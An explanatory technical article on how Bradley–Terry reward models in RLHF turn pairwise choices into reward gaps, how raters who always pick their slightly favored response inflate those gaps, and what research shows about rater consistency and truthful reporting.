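# Exaggerating preference strength by always choosing one's favored response in Bradley–Terry training

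## How pairwise choices become reward scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, turns those choices into numerical scores, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that estimates how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. A person with only a slight preference can therefore make it look strong by always choosing the response they favor.

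### The training process

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and its scores become unreliable on text far from its training data.

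Developers ask people, called raters, to compare responses rather than score them because comparing is easier. Few people could assign a meaningful number to a paragraph, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, but most can say which of two paragraphs they like better. Language models now make some of these comparisons too. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual labels as coming from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

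Teams collect preferences in different formats. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Other teams ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert, the common practice is then to discard the strength and record only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

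A typical training record holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't show whether the preference was slight or strong, so the reward model can learn about strength only from how often similar choices go the same way.

RLHF is still in use, though this stage of training now also includes a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe published openly that September, includes an RLHF stage that collects no new human labels and takes its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public Bradley–Terry reward model. Choices that raters made for one project can therefore shape models that other people train later.

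### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and its classic use is ranking competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. In RLHF the competitors are responses. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and as the gap widens in A's favor, the probability rises toward 100% without reaching it.

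The formula also runs backwards. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of p, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also defines the model by setting the log-odds of a preference equal to the difference between two rewards.

| Probability of choosing A | Odds for A | Reward gap |
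| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Above 50%, each additional percentage point adds more to the gap than the last. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. As the percentage approaches 100%, the gap grows without limit.

A rater who would choose A six times in ten has a graded preference of 60%. The formula doesn't specify why the choices vary. A single rater may waver. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe a different interpretation, which they call canonical, in which each rater's choice is fixed but raters have different biases, so the randomness comes from which rater is drawn from the population. This gives the same formula if the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution.

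The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to both r(A) and r(B) leaves the predicted probability of choosing A over B unchanged. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. If a poem and a recipe answered different prompts, scores of 7 for the poem and 3 for the recipe would not show that the poem was the better response. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the responses their labelers had written had an average score of zero.

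Multiplying all the scores by the same factor changes the predicted preferences. For example, doubling every gap turns a 60% preference into a 69% preference, because the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1. The choice data therefore determine the size of the gaps as well as the order of the responses.

### Fitting the rewards

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice they minimize a loss, which for one comparison is

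loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

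Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times and choose A in 60 of them (own arithmetic). Each choice of A pushes the gap, A's score minus B's, up by the probability the model currently gives B, and each choice of B pushes it down by the probability the model gives A. At a gap of zero, the upward push is 60 × 0.5 = 30 and the downward push is 40 × 0.5 = 20, so the gap widens. It stops at 0.41, where the model gives A a probability of 60% and the pushes balance at 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6 = 24. A gap of 1.39, which would give A a probability of 80%, fits these data worse than no gap at all, with an average loss of 0.78 against 0.69. For a single pair, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed frequency.

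In practice, reward models are rarely trained on 100 judgments of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. Both use the same formula, but Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, while a response in reward modeling usually appears in only one comparison. The fit still works because the reward model is a neural network that computes a score from the text, so each comparison also helps it score similar responses. The "60%" in the example is best thought of as a frequency across many comparisons of the same kind, such as a terse answer against a chatty one, and the exact equality with the log-odds is an idealization.

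*Rufus-Air* describes Bradley–Terry rewards as unbounded and noisy and warns that the higher-scoring response is not always the better one.

### One fit for all raters

The loss depends on which response was chosen and which was rejected, but not on who made the choice, so shuffling the raters' names across the dataset would not change the fitted rewards. The result is a pooled model, a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices. On a given pair, it responds to the pooled frequency, the share of all choices that went to A.

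In this example (own arithmetic), two raters each compare the same pair 100 times. One chooses A 80 times and the other 40 times, so the pooled frequency is 120 out of 200, or 60%, and the fitted reward gap is 0.41. Two raters who each chose A 60 times would produce the same gap. The fit averages the raters' choices, not their reward gaps. Fitted separately, the first two raters would have gaps of 1.39 and −0.41, which average 0.49.

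Researchers acknowledge that this treatment of raters is an assumption of the standard method. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states that the Bradley–Terry model assumes all annotators are identical, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it does not account for differences in the quality of annotators' contributions. Both papers discuss CrowdBT, a variant with an extra parameter for each rater's reliability. The standard RLHF loss has no such parameter.

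Pooling is easy to defend if the raters all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but harder if they want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that in the second case the fit is no longer pure estimation but in effect a voting rule that combines conflicting preferences (with many responses to a prompt, an idealized fit ranks them as the Borda count would). Rawat likewise denies that the pooled score is a neutral "human preference", since it depends on who compared which responses and on the loss used in fitting.

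Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems train only on the majority choice for each pair. A 60–40 split and a 95–5 split then produce the same label. The link between choice frequency and preference strength holds when the loss is computed on the individual choices.

### From reward gaps to the tuned model

A reward gap matters because of what it does to the language model. In the tuning step the optimizer looks for the model that maximizes

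average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the tuned model and the reference model give every response the same probability. The positive number β sets the price of departing. A large β holds the tuned model near the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Notation differs between authors, and Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

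The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best tuned model gives a response y the probability

tuned(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

tuned(A) / tuned(B) = [reference(A) / reference(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The odds between two responses are their reference odds times exp(gap/β). Here too only the gap counts.

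Suppose the reference model is equally likely to generate A and B, and the fitted gap is 0.41, from a pooled frequency of 60% (own arithmetic). With β at 1, the tuned model favors A by 1.5 to 1, the same odds as in the raters' choices. With β at 0.5, the odds are 2.25 to 1. With β at 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, so when the model produces one of the two, it produces A about 98% of the time. A gap of 1.39 with β at 0.1 gives odds of about a million to one. When β is small, small differences in the fitted gap can become large differences in behavior. These figures describe the exact solution to the objective, which an actual training run only approximates, so a particular model's odds may differ.

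Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their starting point was the formula for the tuned model, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln(tuned(y) / reference(y)) + β × ln Z

Substituting this expression for the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the Z terms, because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss is written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can minimize it directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

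Rawat checks this with a toy decision between keeping an old engine and replacing it. For a low-mileage engine, the original rewards were 1 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. The rewards recovered from the tuned probabilities were 0.24 and −1.26. Both had fallen by 0.76, so the gap between them was still 1.5.

Lambert reports that DPO and its variants tend to perform slightly worse in practice than reinforcement learning but remain popular because they are simple. DPO still fits the same choice model to the same pooled, anonymous choices, and Rawat concludes that it inherits the same aggregation problem.

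With either method, a 60% preference produces a reward gap of 0.41 only if the rater's choices split 60–40, which means picking the less favored response four times in ten. The loss doesn't make raters do this, so a rater with a 60% preference can choose the favored response every time.

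## How deterministic choosing enlarges the fitted reward gap

### The arithmetic for one pair

Suppose one rater supplies a share w of all the choices between A and B and prefers A with probability p, which is above 50%. The other raters together choose A with frequency q. If the rater reports sincerely, choosing A in a proportion p of the comparisons, the pooled frequency is

wp + (1 − w)q

Under deterministic choosing the rater picks A every time, and the pooled frequency is

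w + (1 − w)q

The difference is w(1 − p). The fitted gap is the log-odds of the pooled frequency, so it rises as well.

With w = 0.2, p = 0.6 and q = 0.45 (own arithmetic), the rater makes 200 of 1,000 choices and the others make 800, of which 360 go to A. A sincere rater adds 120 choices of A, for a total of 480. The fitted gap is then ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08, so the reward model scores B slightly higher. A deterministic rater adds 200 choices of A, for a total of 560. The gap is then ln(0.56/0.44) = +0.24, so the reward model scores A higher. The 80 additional choices of A reverse the order, although the rater's preference for A is 60% in both cases and the others' choices are the same.

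Tuning can magnify the change. If the reference model is equally likely to generate either response and β is 0.1, the exact solution from the previous section produces A 31% of the time with the sincere gap and 92% of the time with the deterministic one. If developers train only on the majority choice, deterministic choosing flips the recorded label from B to A.

A sincere rater with a 60% preference would have to supply 73% of the choices, instead of 20%, to bring the pooled frequency to the same 0.56.

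Weaker preferences are distorted more, because a rater who is nearly indifferent has more choices to change. In the table, w is 0.2 and q is 0.45 throughout (own arithmetic).

| Rater's preference for A | Pooled frequency, sincere | Pooled frequency, deterministic | Rise in fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 46.2% | 56% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 48% | 56% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 52% | 56% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 55% | 56% | 0.04 |

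The deterministic frequency is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on p. In this example the order reverses only if the preference is below 70%, because above that sincere choices would already have put A ahead.

The effect on the gap also depends on where the other raters stand. If they choose A 90% of the time, the rater with a 60% preference still raises the pooled frequency by eight points, from 84% to 92%, but the gap grows by 0.78. Log-odds are steeper away from an even split. (If the deterministic rater supplied all the choices, no finite gap would fit.)

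A single rater's share of a large dataset may be tiny. At w = 0.01, with the other numbers as before, deterministic choosing moves the gap by less than 0.02. But the derivation also holds when w is the combined share of several raters. Twenty raters who each make 1% of the choices, share the same slight preference, and always follow it have the same effect as one such rater who makes 20%. The formula doesn't show whether any of them gains from this, because it doesn't include the gap they would like the model to have.

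### The same effect in the gradient

Each push on the reward gap described in the previous section equals the choice's label, 1 for A and 0 for B, minus the probability the model currently gives A. The sum of these pushes is proportional to the observed frequency of A minus its predicted probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the same expression, with the sign reversed, as the slope of the loss.

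When the model's reward gap reaches 0.41, it matches that of a sincere rater with a 60% preference, and the updates from the rater's choices cancel out on average.

Ten deterministic choices at the same gap contribute +0.4 each, or +4 in total. Each contribution shrinks as the gap widens but always stays positive. A choice of A contributes +0.12 at a gap of 2 and +0.007 at a gap of 5.

The other raters' choices stop the gap from growing. In the example with 1,000 choices, the fitted gap settles at 0.24, where the model gives A a 56% chance of being chosen. There, the deterministic rater contributes 200 × 0.44 = +88, and the others contribute 360 × 0.44 − 440 × 0.56 = −88. With sincere choices, the fitted gap settles at −0.08, where the two contributions are +24 and −24.

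In a neural network, each training update changes parameters that many responses share, so its effect also depends on the responses themselves. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the size of the update into two factors. One is the prediction error, which for a choice of A is the probability the model gave B. The other is the distance between the two responses' representations, the lists of numbers from which the network computes their scores. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the updates still grew with the distance. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and updates, since a correct solution and a flawed one can be almost identical as text.

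A rater's surplus choices may therefore affect the fitted reward gap more when the pair is a refusal and a full answer than when it is two programs that differ by one line. The one-pair arithmetic doesn't capture this because it assumes that training continues until the pushes balance, but according to Lambert, reward models are usually trained for only one pass through the data.

### Pairs the rater never saw

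Since each comparison also changes how the model scores similar responses, an exaggerated preference can spread to pairs the rater never compared.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on a compared pair changes the reward of an unseen response C. They assume that the representations stay fixed and that training adjusts only the final layer, which converts a representation into a score. After a choice of A over B,

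change in r(C) = η × g × ⟨h(C), h(A) − h(B)⟩

Here h is a response's representation, η is the step size, and g is the probability the model currently gives B. The angle brackets denote the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. C's reward rises if its representation has a larger dot product with A's than with B's.

Suppose each representation has just two entries, one for terseness and one for friendliness (own arithmetic). Response A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), C is (0.8, 0.1) and D is (0.2, 0.7). Choosing A over B moves the gap between C and D 60% as much as the gap between A and B. If the model starts with equal scores and trains only on comparisons of A and B, deterministic choosing in the earlier example moves the gap between C and D from −0.05 to +0.14, which reverses their order.

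A real dataset also contains other comparisons that bear on terseness and friendliness, and these can offset or reinforce the push. The effect also depends on whether the developers train a separate reward model or use DPO, in which the language model's own probabilities define the reward. Razin and colleagues trained both types on four handwritten responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing with it. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the separate reward models were always right and the DPO-style models were right only about 2% of the time. The test was deliberately narrow, but it suggests that under DPO an exaggerated preference for one wording could lower the reward of another wording of the same answer.

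### When the frequencies don't follow the Bradley–Terry model

For two responses, some reward gap always reproduces the pooled frequency, as long as each response wins at least once. With three or more, a single set of rewards may not reproduce all the frequencies, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, for any number of responses, exact rewards exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

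Deterministic choosing easily breaks this condition. Suppose one rater makes 20% of the choices on each pair and always picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, while everyone else splits evenly. The favored response then wins 60% of the time in every pair, which is log-odds of 0.405 (own arithmetic). But if the gaps between A and B and between B and C were both 0.405, the gap between A and C would have to be 0.81, which corresponds to A winning 69% of the time.

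The fitted rewards can't match all three pairs exactly. If raters compare the pairs equally often, the best fit puts neighboring responses 0.27 apart, which gives 57% for the neighboring pairs and 63% for A over C. If the rater had chosen sincerely, with personal gaps of 0.41 between neighbors, the fitted gaps would have been 0.08.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the observed choice frequencies and the model's predicted probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. If the model can represent rewards that reproduce every frequency, minimizing the loss recovers those frequencies. Otherwise the fit is a compromise that approaches the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to them.

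They tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, changing the frequencies so that no rewards could match them exactly but the best approximation stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the original frequencies, which followed the model.

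The theorem takes the frequencies as given. More data from raters who exaggerate would therefore make the estimate of the exaggerated frequencies more precise, but would not bring the fit closer to the raters' graded preferences.

The compromise can also change the order of two responses when no choice between them has changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that with enough data, DPO's implied rewards, like those of an idealized reward model, rank responses by Borda count, which is how often each response wins against the alternatives in the dataset. Suppose that raters compare three pairs equally often (this report's own arithmetic). A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 76% of the time. A's two winning percentages add up to 120 and B's to 116, so A ranks first. Now suppose a rater who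 makes 20% of the choices between B and C switches from choosing B 60% of the time, which matches their preference, to choosing it every time. B's share against C rises to 84% and its total to 124, which puts B first even though A still wins 60% of their direct comparisons.

Xing gives a similar example with a different cause. Raters notice the difference between B and C more easily than the other differences, so the fit ranks B above A even though the majority is right on every pair.

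### Why the pooled model can't detect it

A standard reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalizing across comparisons, as Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out. On one pair, it has nothing to go on except the totals. If A wins n(A) times and B wins n(B) times, the log-likelihood is

n(A) × ln P(A over B) + n(B) × ln P(B over A)

Any two groups of raters with the same total choices of A and B give the same log-likelihood at every gap. Ten raters who each choose A in six of ten comparisons produce 60 choices of A and 40 of B. So do six raters who always choose A and four who always choose B, each making ten comparisons. The 560 choices of A in the main example could also have come from a sincere rater with a 60% preference and other raters who chose A 55% of the time instead of 45%.

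*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. Anonymous forced choices show what share went to each response but not why raters disagreed. An even split might mean that every rater wavers, that raters are certain but evenly divided, or that nobody has a preference and everyone guesses. When two such explanations predict the same share, any test based on the anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. A larger neural network or a longer training run doesn't help, because the information isn't in the data.

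Across several pairs, deterministic choosing can produce frequencies that no set of rewards fits. This misfit isn't enough to identify deterministic choosing, though, because sincere raters with different tastes can also cause it. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model need not follow it as a group.

Xing found a misfit of this kind in about 15,000 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 chatbots. Of the variation in the log-odds, 4.2% was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In simulations, sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5% and rarely produced a result as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and the evidence for it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing attributes such cycles to uneven attention but notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also cause them.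 Cycles in a preference dataset would therefore give a developer little reason to suspect exaggeration in particular.

Asking the same rater the same question twice provides new information. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two answers from one rater disagree with how often answers from two different raters disagree. In a large group of raters who each choose A 60% of the time, both figures are 48%. If 60% of the group always choose A and the rest always choose B, two different raters still disagree about 48% of the time, but no rater ever disagrees with themselves. Repeated answers are scarce, however. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any one user.

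Repeating the question also can't distinguish a rater who overwhelmingly prefers A from one who slightly prefers A but always picks it, because both give the same answer every time.

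## Whether a perfectly consistent rater is misreporting

Developers usually ask raters which of two responses is better. A rater who slightly prefers A and answers "A" every time has told the truth every time. Developers don't ask how strong the preference is, or ask raters to pick the worse response four times in ten. Calling this rater's choices an exaggeration may therefore seem unfair, but whether it is depends on what a 60% preference means.

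### What the 60% can mean

The figure can describe how often one person's judgment wavers, how much people disagree with each other, or a degree of preference that someone states as a number. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), an economic theory paper, calls the first the intrapersonal perspective on variable choices and the second the interpersonal perspective.

Suppose A looks better to the rater six times out of ten, and B looks better the other four. Reporting each impression produces the 60–40 split. If the rater chooses A every time, the four answers given when B looked better are false. But if the rater has thought it over and A now looks better every time, all ten answers are true.

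If the 60% describes disagreement among raters, sixty in a hundred always prefer A and forty always prefer B. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from fixed choices of this kind. An honest rater is then perfectly consistent, and randomizing would distort the result. If all hundred raters picked their own favorite only 60% of the time, they would choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons, and the fitted score gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.08 (own arithmetic). Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows from fixed scores and a random comparison.

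A rater who states a number, by contrast, can misstate it. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that each labeler privately holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pair and may report a different one. A labeler who holds 0.6 and reports 1 has said something false. Their example is a user who rates a response 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the overall rating toward their own less extreme opinion. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, make the same assumption about workers who judge, for instance, which of two traffic reports is right.

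In both papers, the number expresses a belief about which response will turn out to be better or correct, so it measures confidence rather than preference strength. A rater who is certain that A is slightly better could honestly report a number close to 1. In an ordinary forced choice, raters report neither confidence nor strength, so they can't misstate either.

### How theorists define truthful reporting

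*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model to define truthful reporting. Each labeler has their own reward function and reports truthfully if their choices are random draws with the probabilities that this function implies under the model. A labeler who draws from the probabilities of a different function is misreporting. A labeler whose reward for A is 0.405 higher than for B must therefore pick B 40% of the time to count as truthful.

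Rewards in their model are weighted sums of a response's features, so a labeler who multiplies all the weights by ten also multiplies every reward gap by ten. The gap of 0.405 becomes 4.05, and the labeler picks A 98% of the time (own arithmetic). As the multiplier grows, that share approaches 100%, so always choosing A is the limit of this kind of misreport.

The definition doesn't cover a labeler who draws a choice honestly and then changes it. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude this case because including it would blur the line between strategic manipulation and "post hoc noise correction". If a labeler prefers A with 60% probability, ten honest draws will produce A four times or fewer about 17% of the time (own arithmetic). If A comes up four times, changing two choices from B to A gives six out of ten, which represents the labeler's preference better than the honest draws did. Changing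 the other four as well gives ten out of ten, which overstates it. Each change is the same, so only the total distinguishes correction from exaggeration.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) define truthful rating as reporting one's private impression of which item is better. Their theory allows these impressions to follow the Bradley–Terry model, among others. A rater who always reports A is truthful if they see A as better every time, but is using what Chen and colleagues call an uninformed strategy if they would report A whatever they saw, even though the records would be identical. Each rater in their mechanism judges only one pair, so they don't need to specify whether the same rater would see that pair differently next time.

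The two definitions agree about a rater whose impressions vary 60–40, since reporting each impression produces the required random draws. They disagree about a rater with a slight but steady preference. Chen and colleagues' definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of honesty, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' is closer to what a developer needs if the fitted gap is supposed to measure preference strength. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition assumes that every labeler's own choices are random in the Bradley–Terry way, an assumption Sun and colleagues' derivation doesn't need.

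### Always favoring one kind of response

The objection is weaker when the 60% describes a type of comparison, as it usually does in practice, instead of a single pair.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, each with a terse answer and a chatty one, and thinks the terse answer is better in 60 of them. If the rater answers truthfully, terse answers win 60% of the time. To choose the terse answer in all 100 pairs, the rater must misreport their preference in 40 of them, so they can't defend themselves by saying they only reported which answer they preferred.

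Another rater might find the terse answer slightly better in every one of the 100 pairs, and would produce the same record by answering truthfully.

### Why one person's choices vary

Economists have long known that people often choose differently when asked the same question twice. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) groups the explanations into three classes: people's tastes may change from moment to moment, they may have stable tastes but make mistakes, or they may vary their answers on purpose.

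A rater who stops choosing B, the response they favor less, reports their preference more accurately if those choices were mistakes, but hides real fluctuations in their taste if those caused the choices.

Agranov and Ortoleva had people choose between lotteries. They first asked each question three times at intervals, without warning, then announced that they would repeat questions and asked most of the same ones three times in a row. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question, and 71% still did when the repetitions were announced and in a row. Most of that 71% said afterward that they had varied their answers deliberately, typically to hedge, and the experimenters concluded that deliberate mixing was the main cause of the variation.

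Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute this. They point out that the lottery pairs in the earlier experiment were either nearly tied or very unequal, so the labels "hard" and "easy" accounted for almost all the effect of preference strength. In a new experiment, they used 20 lottery pairs to estimate how much each participant valued different payoffs, then examined repeated choices on 37 other pairs. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference. Some chose to randomize when openly offered the option, but the mix they chose didn't match the proportions in their repeated choices. In another experiment, where a coin flip cost money, participants chose it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did.

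This is good evidence that, for one person and one kind of task, inconsistency is a sign of weak preference. But a more consistent person doesn't necessarily have stronger preferences than a less consistent one, because people may also differ in how noisy their judgment is. Suppose two raters have the same underlying preference, but one judges with a tenth of the random error. If the noisier rater picks A 60% of the time, the more precise one picks it 98% of the time (own arithmetic). The labeler who multiplied every weight by ten also produced 98%, so no amount of choice data could distinguish the honest, precise rater from the noisier one who overstates.

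### What asking twice reveals

If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, independently, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

A sincere rater with a 60% preference makes the same choice on a repeated pair 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time (own arithmetic). This rises to 68% for an 80% preference and about 90% for a 95% preference. A deterministic rater makes the same choice 100% of the time.

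A few repeats are enough to show the difference. If ten pairs were each shown twice, a rater who chose the favored response with 60% probability each time would repeat all ten answers only about once in 700 tries. The test only measures consistency, though, so an honest rater with steady judgment would also score 100%, as would someone who remembers the earlier answers and wants to seem reliable.

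Some language models are consistent raters because of their temperature setting. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen language models as judges of responses at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable output instead of sampling. A judge that assigns "A" a probability of 60% will then answer "A" practically every time. It is choosing deterministically, though nobody intended to gain influence this way. The developer could recover the 60% by sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature or by reading the probability directly, but a human rater has no equivalent setting to change.

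Showing a rater the same pair more than once is more informative when the rater's choice changes. A rater who often reverses is not choosing deterministically on those pairs, but one who never reverses could be exaggerating strategically or could simply have steady preferences. A developer who wants to know how strong the preference is has to measure it another way, such as by asking the rater to state its strength or perhaps by timing the response.

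### How steady raters are

The most direct recent evidence on preferences between chatbot responses comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared answers to their own earlier ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons with their first choices hidden, and they chose the same response 68% of the time.

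| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Implied choice probability (own arithmetic) | Implied reward gap (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% | 0.88 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% | 1.39 |

The last two columns apply the agreement formula in reverse, assuming that every comparison in a row was equally close. Under that assumption, "much better" corresponds to about twice the reward gap of "slightly better", which gives some support to treating inconsistency as a measure of preference strength. But the 15-point difference in agreement could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 11 points even before accounting for only ten people having made all these choices. The scale also included "about the same", so a rater who chose that the second time would count as having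 changed their answer without having reversed their preference.

Raters were steadier in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers departed from a participant's usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. A rater with a 60% preference would depart from it about 40% of the time in the long run. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of similar questions, ran ten sessions over two weeks and found that answers changed about 10–18% of the time on controversial scenarios.

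Keswani and colleagues also tested what predicts stability. They fitted a Bradley–Terry-style model to each participant's other choices and used it to estimate how close the options in each repeated scenario were for that person. Answers were less stable when the options were closer, as expected if inconsistency reflects weak preference. But at the same closeness, people who weighed more of the patients' features were also less stable. So two people could have equally strong preferences by this estimate and still reverse themselves at different rates. The estimate isn't fully independent of consistency, because erratic choices shrink the fitted weights and make the options in every scenario look closer.

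The participants also seemed to change their answers for different reasons. Some relied more and more on the feature they considered most important, while others kept shifting the weight they gave to each feature. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show whether a person has reconsidered or is just tired. A developer might want to keep changes that come from reconsidering and discard those that come from fatigue.

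At the other extreme, annotators can be very steady and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when a pair came back after a long delay in reversed order, but agreement between annotators was much weaker. For overall similarity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference, but Sun and colleagues' derivation also assumes steady individuals who disagree.

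Inconsistency can also mean that a rater has no preference. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer given without holding an opinion. They examined 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, where one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected cases with large differences, these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

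Guessing and a genuine tie can both produce an even split in forced choices, but a developer deciding whether to collect more data or rewrite the question would want to know which one caused it.

Wu's experiment with human raters gives another reason to doubt that every choice expresses a settled preference. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four of those trials, they were then shown the response they had rejected, told they had chosen it, and asked to explain why. Participants explicitly objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

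Wu concludes that the way developers elicit preferences partly creates them. The experiment supports this less directly than a repeated comparison would, because participants never judged the pair again. The page showed only one response, and some participants who reported nothing wrong gave explanations that matched their original choice. A person can also have a real preference between two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget which one they picked. The 9% therefore can't be converted into a choice probability or a reward gap.

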